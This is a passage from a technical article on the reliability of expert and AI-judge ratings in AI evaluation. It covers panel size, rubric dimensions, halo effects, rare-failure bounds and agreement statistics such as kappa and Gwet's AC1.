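| 0.269 | 0.52 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.647 | 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Three experts per answer is a common choice, which is enough in the last row of the table but far too few in the first. Few developers could pay 42 psychiatrists to read one answer. When the required number is that high, developers should find out why the raters disagree, and perhaps rewrite the question or the rubric, before hiring anyone.

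The formula assumes that the extra raters come from the same pool as the original ones, score independently and are equally consistent. It also assumes that the new answers vary in quality as much as those in the original study. If different raters will score different answers, the starting ICC should be the absolute-agreement form. It must also be the ICC for one rater, because the ICC for the average of several raters would make the required panel look too small.

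### Why shared bias survives averaging

A preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for long answers, pushes every rating in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. It can also make a panel look more reliable. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a variance of 1, and so does each rater's independent error. The single-rater ICC is then 0.50. Now suppose all the raters also reward length, which is unrelated to quality in this set, and that this adds a variance of 0.5. The ICC rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, because the raters agree about length. Ten raters' average scores would have an apparent reliability of 0.94, but only 62.5% of their variance would reflect quality (author's calculation, with invented figures).

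Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI judges that favour whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal this preference, which reliability statistics can't detect if all the judges share it. To test whether experts favour answers of a certain length, an evaluator could ask them to rate a short and a long version of the same content.

Raters may also share only part of their error, in which case each extra rater adds less information than the formula predicts. Anand found that AI judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel drawn from one family provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

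### What a target of 0.80 means

Anand calls 0.80 the "conventional" threshold, but at that level a fifth of the variance in the averaged scores is still error. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). At 0.80 this is 0.45 standard deviations, so a 95% interval extends nearly 0.9 standard deviations either side of a score (author's calculation). That may be good enough for picking out the worst tenth of a varied set of answers, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two answers with similar scores.

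Reliability also depends on how much the things being rated differ. In the earlier worked example, the variance between answers was 1.33 and the residual variance was 0.33, which gave a relative reliability of 0.80. If the variance between answers were only 0.33, reliability would fall to 0.50, even with the same raters being just as careful. Reliability also falls as competing AI systems become more alike. When Anand kept only ten leading models, real differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of the four question sets.

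For these reasons Brennan suggests that an investigator may reasonably accept a low coefficient if the standard error is small enough for the purpose. A developer comparing two systems can calculate the smallest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance as roughly 1.96 × √(2 × relative error). In the science assessment with ten tasks and one rater, this is 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (author's calculation). Two students half a point apart could therefore easily swap places on another set of tasks, even though the assessment's reliability is 0.82.

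Published claims about AI often concern smaller differences than this. Anand collected 17 reported improvements on MT-Bench, and all were smaller than the smallest difference a single judge could detect on that benchmark.

### Pass or fail decisions

Suppose a hospital will adopt a system only if its true average is at least 2 out of 4. The relevant error is then the absolute error. Brennan calculates that, with eight tasks and one rater, a student in the science assessment would pass with 95% confidence at an observed score of 2.6 or more and fail at 1.4 or less, while scores in between would be inconclusive. Narrowing the 95% interval to a total width of one point would take twelve tasks with one rater, or about ten with three raters.

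The same problem arises when a clinic screens individual answers. In the worked example, one rater's absolute error variance was 0.89 + 0.33 = 1.22. An answer with a true score of 3.5 should pass a cutoff of 3, but one randomly chosen rater would fail it 33% of the time. The average of three raters would fail it 22% of the time, and the average of nine, 9% of the time. The average of three would fail an answer with a true score of 4.5 less than 1% of the time (author's calculations, assuming normally distributed errors). It therefore makes sense to start with a small panel and send answers near the cutoff to more experts.

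Evaluators need to be careful about how they report such a procedure. Many assessments call in a third rater when two scores differ by more than a point, and the final pair of scores then often differs by at most a point. Brennan shows that this makes the standard error look small almost automatically. If 36% of the final pairs differ by one point and the rest agree, the standard error is 0.30 points. The procedure improves the scores only if the third rater judges the right thing, which may not happen if that rater has seen the first two scores or doesn't know the rubric.

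### Rare but severe failures

A system can have an excellent average score and still recommend a fatal dose once in a few hundred answers. The reliability of expert ratings indicates almost nothing about this risk, so the number of cases needed to assess it must be worked out separately.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. With no failures in 300 cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 (author's calculations).

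Three doctors who each read the same 100 answers produce 300 ratings but cover only 100 cases, so the bound is 3%. The cases must also be independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. Three hundred variations on thirty patients provide less evidence than three hundred patients. Testers who deliberately look for dangerous answers may find more of them, but their results can't show how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

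Experts also miss failures. If one doctor spots 70% of dangerous answers, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper bound on the true rate at 1.4%, not 1%. A second reader helps, but less than new cases would. Two doctors who miss failures independently would together catch 91%, but with the same 300 ratings they could cover only 150 cases, and the bound would rise to 2.2% (author's calculations). It would be better to have the second doctor check the answers the first one flags, since false alarms can make a system look more dangerous than it is.

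### Small pilots

All these calculations depend on estimates of variance components. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on evaluations scored by AI, recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in real use, to identify the sources of variance. This is sensible, but a small pilot gives only rough estimates.

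Suppose three doctors rate each of 30 answers, and the estimated single-rater ICC is 0.269. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.51, so the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 could be anywhere from 4 to nearly 80. With 200 answers, the interval narrows to about 0.18 to 0.36, or between 8 and 19 raters (author's calculations, using the standard F-based interval for a design in which each answer has its own raters). A pilot of 30 answers can show that one rater is too few, but not how many are needed. Evaluators could hire raters in stages and re-estimate the variance components as ratings come in.

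The variance between systems is especially hard to estimate because studies usually include few systems. Even with 42 systems in Anand, the uncertainty in this variance exceeded 100% of its value. The smallest detectable difference doesn't depend on the variance between systems, and the uncertainty in that difference was only about 7%. A pilot with four or five AI systems is therefore a better guide to measurement error than to reliability.

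The pilot also has to use the same kind of rater as the main study. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two essay tasks with two raters gave a relative reliability of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

### Splitting a fixed budget

For average scores, the best design under the formulas is to rate as many cases as possible once each, provided the evaluator can rotate enough raters. An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), likewise found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied a different task, predicting how a panel would label emotions in conversations. In all 15 budget comparisons, spreading a fixed number of labels across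 more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. On one dataset, the first extra label on an item reduced prediction error by 0.583 units and the second by 0.221.

Two papers from researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology appear to support collecting many ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 100 responses per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than fewer responses on more items.

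The explanation lies mostly in what they measure. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated two models that predict human labels, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably tell them apart. When the test was whether a model matched the most common human label, one rating per item was usually best. When the test was whether a model reproduced the full spread of opinion, such as 60% of people calling a comment toxic, the best designs used far more ratings per item. On a dataset of social media comments, the first test needed 2,500 ratings at one per comment, while the second needed 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment.

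An evaluator who wants to know which system gives better medical answers on average is usually closer to the first situation. Many ratings per case are worthwhile when disagreement itself matters, for instance if a system should reflect the range of views among psychiatrists. The simulations used datasets about toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and job-related tweets, not doctors' grades of clinical answers, and Pandita and colleagues did not collect new data to test the designs they recommended.

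Their 2025 simulations treated every rating as independent, although in practice each person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking who gave which rating. On the social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed for the majority-label test rose from 500 to 2,500. Evaluators who treat ratings from the same person as independent can therefore badly underestimate how many they need.

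Costs can change the best split. Writing and checking a realistic clinical case may take longer than grading the answers to it. If each case has its own raters, the number of raters per case that gives the least relative error for the money is

√[(cost of a case / cost of a rating) × (σ²(sr) + σ²(scr,e)) / σ²(sc)]

where one rating means one expert's scores for all the systems' answers to that case (author's derivation). Suppose a case costs $90 and a rating $30. With the components from the science assessment, the formula gives 0.95, so one rater per case is best even though cases are expensive. If the rater components were three times as large as σ²(sc), it would give three raters. When cases are almost free, as when a hospital already has thousands of real queries, the best number is one.

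If a cheaper rater, such as an AI judge, is also available, evaluators must decide what share of cases to send to the expensive rater. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best share when those cases are picked at random. It depends on the ratio of the two raters' costs and on how the cheap rater's average squared error, measured against the expensive rater's scores, compares with the variance of those scores. If the expensive rater is a single doctor, that doctor's mistakes count as correct in this calculation.

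## How many rubric dimensions

Besides the number of raters and cases, an evaluator has to choose how many dimensions to score. Adding a dimension takes little time, since a doctor who has just read an answer for accuracy can rate its safety in another minute. The developer also learns something from the safety score that the accuracy score doesn't show. But both scores come from the same doctor reading the same answer in the same mood, so the second does little to correct that doctor's mistakes, and it doesn't show how the system would handle other questions.

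Each added dimension also reduces the number of answers an expert can score in the same time. If reading an answer takes four minutes and scoring each dimension takes one, a doctor can score 150 answers on four dimensions in twenty hours, or 100 answers on eight.

### Dimensions as a fixed facet

Unlike raters and cases, dimensions are normally a fixed facet. An evaluator picks accuracy, completeness and safety because those three matter, and wouldn't accept spelling and politeness as substitutes. If answers score higher on clarity than on completeness, the difference therefore isn't measurement error.

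Treating dimensions as random can greatly lower a reliability figure. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of an instrument to measure knowledge*, 60 learners in the health professions rated their own knowledge, skills and attitudes concerning quality improvement. The analysis treated these three subscales as random, so it counted the differences between their averages, 35% of the variance, as error. Absolute reliability was 0.605. With the subscales fixed, the same variance components give about 0.98 (author's calculation). Treating the subscales as fixed is more sensible, but the higher figure is flattering because all the ratings were self-ratings.

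### The reliability of a composite score

A composite score is a weighted sum of the scores on several dimensions. Its reliability depends on how the dimensions vary together as well as on how reliable each one is. As before, let S be the variance of true scores and N the error variance of one rating. For two dimensions with weights w₁ and w₂,

true variance = w₁²S₁ + w₂²S₂ + 2w₁w₂S₁₂

error variance = w₁²N₁ + w₂²N₂ + 2w₁w₂N₁₂

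S₁₂ is the covariance of the true scores, and N₁₂ is the covariance of one rater's errors on the two dimensions. Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances. *Composite Reliability of Workplace Based Assessment of International Medical Graduates* combines three types of assessment of doctors in this way, with a percentage weight for each.

Suppose accuracy and completeness have equal weight, and each has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so one rater's reliability on either is 0.50. The true scores correlate at 0.6, because careful answers tend to be both accurate and complete. The true variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. If the rater's errors on the two dimensions are independent, the error variance is 2 and reliability rises to 3.2 / 5.2 = 0.62. If the errors also correlate at 0.6, the error variance is also 3.2 and reliability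 stays at 0.50, so adding the second dimension doesn't make the score more reliable.

| Correlation between a rater's errors | Reliability of the composite | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The last column (author's calculations, with invented figures) shows Cronbach's alpha rising as the composite gets worse, because alpha counts any agreement between a rater's own scores as a sign of reliability. A safer method is to have at least two raters, add up each rater's dimension scores, and calculate the ICC of the totals, which accounts for correlated errors properly. In this example, adding a second rater also improves reliability more than adding a second dimension. With errors correlated at 0.6, two doctors who both score accuracy and completeness would reach a reliability of 0.67.

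### Multivariate generalizability theory

Multivariate generalizability theory extends this to every source of variation. It estimates variance components for each dimension, as an ordinary G study does, and also the covariances between dimensions. An investigator can then calculate the reliability of each dimension and of the total from one analysis, as *A Generalizability Analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire for Chinese Adolescents* explains. *A Generalizability Analysis of the Mobile Phone Addiction Tendency Scale* reports reliabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 for the scale's four dimensions and 0.91 for the total.

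*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* applied the method to 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. The seven AI raters, from GPT-3.5 to o1, are now old, but the results for the two human raters still illustrate the method. The two fixed task types were telling a story and answering an email. The arithmetic would be the same if they were two rubric dimensions, accuracy and completeness.

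The students' true scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.80. The student-by-rater effects correlated at about 0.50, so a rater who overrated a student's stories tended to overrate that student's emails too. With two raters and two tasks of each type, relative reliability was 0.755 for stories and 0.719 for emails, compared with 0.81 for both together. Without the correlated rater errors, the combined figure would have been only slightly higher, at 0.83, because the student-by-rater component was small. Raters' leniency was almost perfectly correlated across the two task types, so marking both would barely have reduced a strict rater's effect on the level of the scores. The correlations and the 0.83 are the author's calculations.

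The raters also scored task completion, delivery and language use. For the same design, the published components give reliabilities of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.72 (author's calculations), all lower than the 0.81 for the single overall score. The raters decided on the overall score first, which could have influenced how they scored the three dimensions. The study analysed the three dimensions separately, without covariances between them, so it can't show whether this happened.

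### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the halo effect when an overall impression drives every score. A doctor who likes the clear layout of the bariatric answer might also rate it more generously for completeness and safety. High correlations between dimensions don't prove a halo effect. In one set of expert ratings, the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which could reflect a halo effect or a real link between the two.

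Comparing correlations within and between raters can help show whether they judge each dimension separately. Suppose a doctor's accuracy scores correlate at 0.6 with the same doctor's completeness scores, but at only 0.3 with another doctor's completeness scores. The answers can explain the 0.3, and the excess comes from the rater. (The earlier example produces these values when errors correlate at 0.6.) This comparison misses any bias that both doctors share, such as a liking for long answers. An evaluator could look for shared bias by planting altered answers. If changing one dose in a well-written answer lowers its clarity scores, the raters aren't judging clarity separately from accuracy.

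Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested AI essay graders for halo, where a grader's overall impression of an essay influences its scores on separate competencies. Twelve AI graders scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies, and most also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then took the gaps between actual and predicted scores and correlated them across competencies. If a grader's gaps on two competencies rise and fall together, halo is a likely reason. These correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

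Sunkavalli calls it unresolved whether the AI judges show more halo than human raters, and that seems right. The planned comparison, with people who had marked different essays on a different rubric, suggested slightly more halo in the AI judges. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median on the halo statistic was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. But the statistic is unstable. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to them alone.

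The audit has clearer evidence for one remedy, which is to score each competency separately. When six of the cheaper judges did this, using one call per competency, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although this test was exploratory. With human experts, an evaluator could have each doctor score every answer on one dimension before starting the next, or give different dimensions to different doctors. Both take more reading time.

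Severity was a much bigger problem than halo. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. Using five competencies didn't average out the difference. The 219-point gap between the two judges averages about 44 points per competency, which is more than one 40-point scoring step. Every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing a judge by correlation would have missed the differences in severity.

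### Reliability by dimension

A panel's reliability can differ from one rubric item to another. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent texts for 70 rheumatology patients. Each patient had one text written by DeepSeek-V4-pro and one by a physician. After a two-hour training session, three rheumatologists scored all 140 texts on 13 items without knowing which texts were the model's. The ICC ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across items, and nine items reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70.

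Those figures are for the average of three raters. For a single rater, the range is about 0.27 to 0.94 (author's calculation), so one rheumatologist's label would be excellent evidence on one item and poor evidence on another.

The highest values should be read with some caution because the analysis pools AI and physician texts. On alternative treatments, the AI texts had a median score of 5 and the physicians' texts 1. Raters can agree on that difference and still disagree about which of two AI texts covers alternatives better. On basic information, both groups had a median of 9, so a low ICC there could be due more to similar texts than to inconsistent raters.

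The same unevenness appears in *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of an assistant for maternal health. Chance-corrected agreement between its experts was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for fit with the local setting and 0.14 for communication. If a developer trained a model on all three scores and trusted them equally, the communication scores would add mostly noise.

### Choosing dimensions that matter

Raters can also give consistent scores on a dimension that has little to do with the outcome the developer cares about. Hardy and Kim (2026) studied this in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, using trained experts' ratings of maths lessons in American primary schools. The experts had rated items such as behaviour management and how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. Hardy and Kim compared each rating with the teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much pupils learned beyond what their earlier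 results predicted, and examined what explained the variation in the squared gap between the two.

The rubric items explained 33.8% of the error, meaning the distance between the raters' scores and pupils' learning. The interaction between item and lesson explained another 25.2%, and raters' reactions to particular items or lessons explained 17.3%. Raters' general tendencies explained none. Because error was measured against learning, the result doesn't show that the raters agreed with one another. It suggests that what the experts were asked to score mattered more than who did the scoring, and that hiring more raters wouldn't fix this.

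The estimate for items is rough because the main analysis had only four items. Value added is also a noisy measure of a single lesson. In Hardy and Kim's preliminary checks, the rank correlation between expert ratings and value added was only 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the item. Medical evaluators rarely have even a noisy outcome measure like this, since few studies follow patients to find out whether answers that doctors rated "complete" led to better care.

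### Yes-or-no criteria and five-point scales

Many evaluators try to make judgments more reliable by replacing a scale with yes-or-no criteria. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives some support for this, though its annotators weren't domain experts. They graded changes in a language model's answers on five levels, and the researchers then collapsed the same labels into two. Chance-corrected agreement between two people was 0.68 on two levels and either 0.45 or 0.54 on five (the paper gives both figures). The researchers attribute the lower agreement to the rubric, which didn't clearly distinguish between a partial correction, an unchanged answer and a worse one.

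Collapsing a scale worked there because "corrected or not" is a natural dividing line. When quality varies smoothly, a cutoff loses information. Suppose two doctors' scores on a fine scale correlate at 0.60, and the evaluator records only whether each score is above or below the middle. The doctors' labels will match on about 70% of answers but correlate at only 0.41. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would then take six doctors, instead of the three needed with the fine scale (author's calculations, assuming normally distributed scores).

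A yes-or-no label can't show whether an answer failed badly or narrowly. On a five-point scale, two doctors can both give a 3 for completeness when one is thinking of vitamin A and the other of follow-up appointments. Scales can also miss specific faults. In the consent study, AI and physician texts both had a median score of 4 for fidelity to the patient's records, with no significant difference. But two other doctors checked the texts statement by statement and found unsupported claims about the patient in 19 of the 70 AI texts and in none of the physicians' texts. The composite score still favoured the AI by 60 to 50, with nearly all of that lead coming from the items on benefits, risks and alternatives.

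Splitting a judgment into small criteria can also go wrong. An evaluator could replace "Is this answer complete?" with questions such as "Does it mention vitamin B12?" and "Does it mention iron?", and three doctors would rarely disagree. But an answer could meet every criterion and still recommend the tests at the wrong intervals, or bury the one urgent instruction in a list of twenty. The same problem arises when graders divide lawyers' answers into points. Asking for a single overall rating alongside the criteria is an easy safeguard. If an answer meets every criterion but the doctor gives it a low overall rating, the criteria are probably missing something.

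A yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two rounds of annotation of 50 items. Agreement on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, was only 0.622. The two rounds typically differed over whether an omission counted as a factual gap. The paper warns against averaging agreement figures across criteria, because it calculated agreement differently for ordered scales.

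### When to merge, split or drop a dimension

Two dimensions are candidates for merging when the total score predicts the true score on each dimension better than that dimension's own score does. *Validation of the StimQ2*, a study of a questionnaire for parents, describes Haberman and Sinharay's test for this, which compares a dimension's reliability with the share of the variance in its true scores that the total can predict. In the earlier example, suppose the true scores for accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.9 and the errors are independent. The total predicts 62% of the variance in true accuracy, while the accuracy score predicts only 50%, so reporting accuracy separately adds noise. If the true scores correlate at 0.6, the total and the accuracy score predict true accuracy about equally well (author's calculations).

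*The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (Meijer, Boevé and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of analysis to college exams and discusses research that warns against routinely reporting subscores. Its *Corrigendum* (2018) reports that the total score predicted 80% of the variance in true scores on each of two subtests, one conceptual and one factual, so a separate score for either would have needed a reliability above 0.80 to be worth reporting.

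Splitting a dimension makes sense when raters use one word for two things. The disagreement over omissions in *Autorubric* would probably shrink if annotators scored accuracy and completeness separately. Splitting also makes sense when two faults need different remedies, as invented facts and missing facts do.

Low reliability alone is a poor reason to drop a dimension. If experts disagree about safety, the evaluator should first try clearer definitions and more raters, because leaving safety out would only hide the problem. Averaging safety into a composite score can also hide problems, so a dangerous answer should fail however well it scores on other dimensions. The evaluator should drop dimensions that wouldn't change any decision or have no plausible connection to the outcome, and can use the time saved to rate more cases.

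## Kappa and other agreement statistics

Evaluators often ask experts to choose a category, such as safe or unsafe, instead of giving a score. The simplest measure of reliability for these labels is raw agreement, the percentage of answers that two raters label the same way. It can be high even when the raters pay no attention. Two doctors who each labelled 90% of answers safe at random would agree on 82% of all answers, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

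Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts that his first example had two clinical psychologists sorting people into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, worked out from how often each rater uses each label, as in the 82% above. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

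### Three sets of answers with the same raw agreement

Suppose two doctors label 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 90. On the other ten, each doctor says "unsafe" five times. The table shows three ways this could happen (author's calculations, with invented counts). AC1 is an alternative to kappa, explained below.

| Set | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on unsafe |
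|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Skewed | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| No shared flags | 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the balanced set, each doctor calls half the answers unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the skewed set, each doctor calls 10% unsafe, so chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the set with no shared flags, chance agreement is 0.905, slightly higher than the doctors' actual agreement of 0.90.

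The last column gives the agreement on the "unsafe" class alone. It is twice the number of answers that both doctors called unsafe, divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels they gave. For the skewed set this is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50, so if one doctor flagged an answer, there is a 50% chance that the other did too.

This column is the most useful one for an overseer. A hospital that relies on one doctor to stop dangerous answers needs to know whether a second doctor would have stopped the same ones. The second doctor would nearly always have done so in the balanced set and never in the set with no shared flags, although raw agreement is 90% in both. Agreement on the safe class is between 0.90 and 0.95 in all three sets, so a hospital that checked only that figure would miss the problem.

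Class-specific agreement is not corrected for chance, so two doctors who each flagged half the answers at random would score 0.50. When both doctors flag the same share of answers, as here, correcting class-specific agreement for that share gives exactly kappa. For the skewed set, this is (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe.

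*Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports average agreement of 0.97 when clinicians judged that a finding was absent, but only 0.25 when they judged that it was present. A model trained to detect such findings would learn mainly from the labels that mark them as present.

Agreement on a rare class is also hard to estimate. In the skewed set, only 15 answers received an "unsafe" label from either doctor, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.26 to 0.74 (author's calculation, Wilson interval). To estimate agreement on unsafe answers more precisely, an evaluator needs to collect more of them.

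### Ordered scales and larger panels

Ordinary kappa counts a 1 against a 2 on a five-point scale as just as serious as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, a four-point gap between ratings counts four times as much as a one-point gap with linear weights, and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that quadratic-weighted kappa estimates an intraclass correlation, so the two are roughly comparable.

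The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In the worked example with three answers, rater 1 gave 5, 4 and 3, and rater 3 gave 3, 2 and 1. Ordinary kappa is −0.13, linear-weighted kappa is 0 and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.25 (author's calculations). Three answers are too few for real use. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale.

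Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when each expert has rated only some of the answers, such as when three doctors from a pool of twelve rate each answer. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can choose a measure of the distance between ratings that suits categories, ranks or numerical scores.

Alpha calculates chance disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of using a label. This usually makes little difference. Alpha for the three sets above is 0.80, 0.45 and −0.05 (author's calculations), so switching from kappa to alpha does not avoid low values on skewed data.

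Fleiss's kappa is another common choice for larger panels. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). Scott's pi is an older statistic that also pools the labels.

### The prevalence and bias paradoxes

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two odd features of kappa. One is that, at the same raw agreement, kappa falls when one label becomes much more common than the other, as in the table, where it drops from 0.80 to 0.44. Researchers now usually call this the prevalence paradox.

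The bias paradox is that kappa can be higher when raters use a label at different rates, even if they agree no more often. Suppose two doctors rate 100 answers and agree on 60, calling 45 safe and 15 unsafe. If each doctor says "unsafe" in half of the 40 disagreements, kappa is 0.12. If, in a second pair, one doctor says "unsafe" in all 40, kappa rises to 0.25 (author's calculations). That doctor flags 55% of answers as unsafe and the other flags 15%, so they would agree less often by chance, which raises kappa for the same 60% agreement. But for a developer who wants to use the doctors interchangeably, the second pair is no better than the first. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.13 for both pairs.

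A higher kappa is therefore not always better, although differences between raters can also lower it. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Four of them each call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, while the fifth calls 60% abnormal. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings, and the version of Cohen's kappa for several raters is 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, these figures rise to 88% and 0.75. A reader who saw only the 0.45 might conclude that the whole panel was inconsistent, when most of the disagreement involved one person.

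### The case for AC1

Kappa's correction assumes that raters might have guessed on every case. Gwet objected in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) that experts guess only when they are unsure. If two doctors both call 90% of answers safe, they may have correctly recognised that 90% are safe. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) also calls kappa's "always guess" model unrealistic.

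Gwet's alternative, AC1, counts chance agreement only where at least one rater guessed. A guess between two labels produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is half the proportion of cases that involve guessing. Nobody can observe that proportion. Gwet approximates it by how evenly the raters use the two labels, on the reasoning that pure guessing would give a 50:50 split. If p is the average share of answers labelled unsafe, the approximation is 4p(1 − p), and chance agreement is half of that:

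AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2p(1 − p)

For the skewed set, γ is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. AC2, the weighted version for ordered scales, gives partial credit for close but different ratings.

Gwet also argued that a good statistic should not change much when the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two doctors each classify 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5% of the time, whatever share of the answers is unsafe. When half the answers are unsafe, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. When only 5% are unsafe, kappa falls to 0.45 and AC1 rises to 0.89 (author's calculations).

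The fall in kappa is misleading as a measure of the doctors' skill, but their flags have become less trustworthy. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are unsafe, each doctor would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 48 safe ones. Half of the "unsafe" labels would be false alarms, which a developer would have to account for when training a safety classifier on one doctor's labels.

### The case against AC1

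Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that γ, AC1's term for chance agreement, is also the probability that two independent raters would disagree if both used the label at rate p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As labels become more lopsided, expected disagreement shrinks, so AC1 rises even if observed agreement stays the same.

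AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. The two doctors who each labelled 90% of answers safe at random would have an AC1 of 0.78 (author's calculation). AC1 can even be high when agreement is as low as possible. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give a positive label to 90% of cases and disagree on 20% of cases, the most they can at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

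The set with no shared flags is a similar worst case. Each doctor flags five answers and none of the flags coincide, so the doctors could not have agreed less without changing how often they flag. AC1 is still 0.89, its highest value in the table. Gwet used an example with the same feature to show kappa's faults. Two raters both classify 118 of 125 people as positive and disagree on the other seven, so they never agree on a negative. Gwet expects such raters to have high reliability, and AC1 is 0.94 (author's calculation). That expectation is reasonable if the raters' task is to recognise positives, but the data contain no evidence that they can recognise a negative.

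The same weakness would affect a test of an AI judge. If a doctor flagged 5% of answers as unsafe and the judge labelled every answer safe, their AC1 would be 0.95 and their kappa would be 0 (author's calculation).

Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate role. AC1 is a reasonable supplement when both labels matter equally and the aim is to describe overall consistency. The objections to it are more serious for overseers looking for rare failures, because AC1 is least sensitive to disagreement about those failures.

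### Two studies of legal text

Two studies from 2026 relied on Gwet's statistics because their experts gave nearly everything high marks. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state the legal rules in decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a PhD in law checked whether each of 100 statements had the parts that a legal proposition needs, and then rated qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source from 1 to 3.

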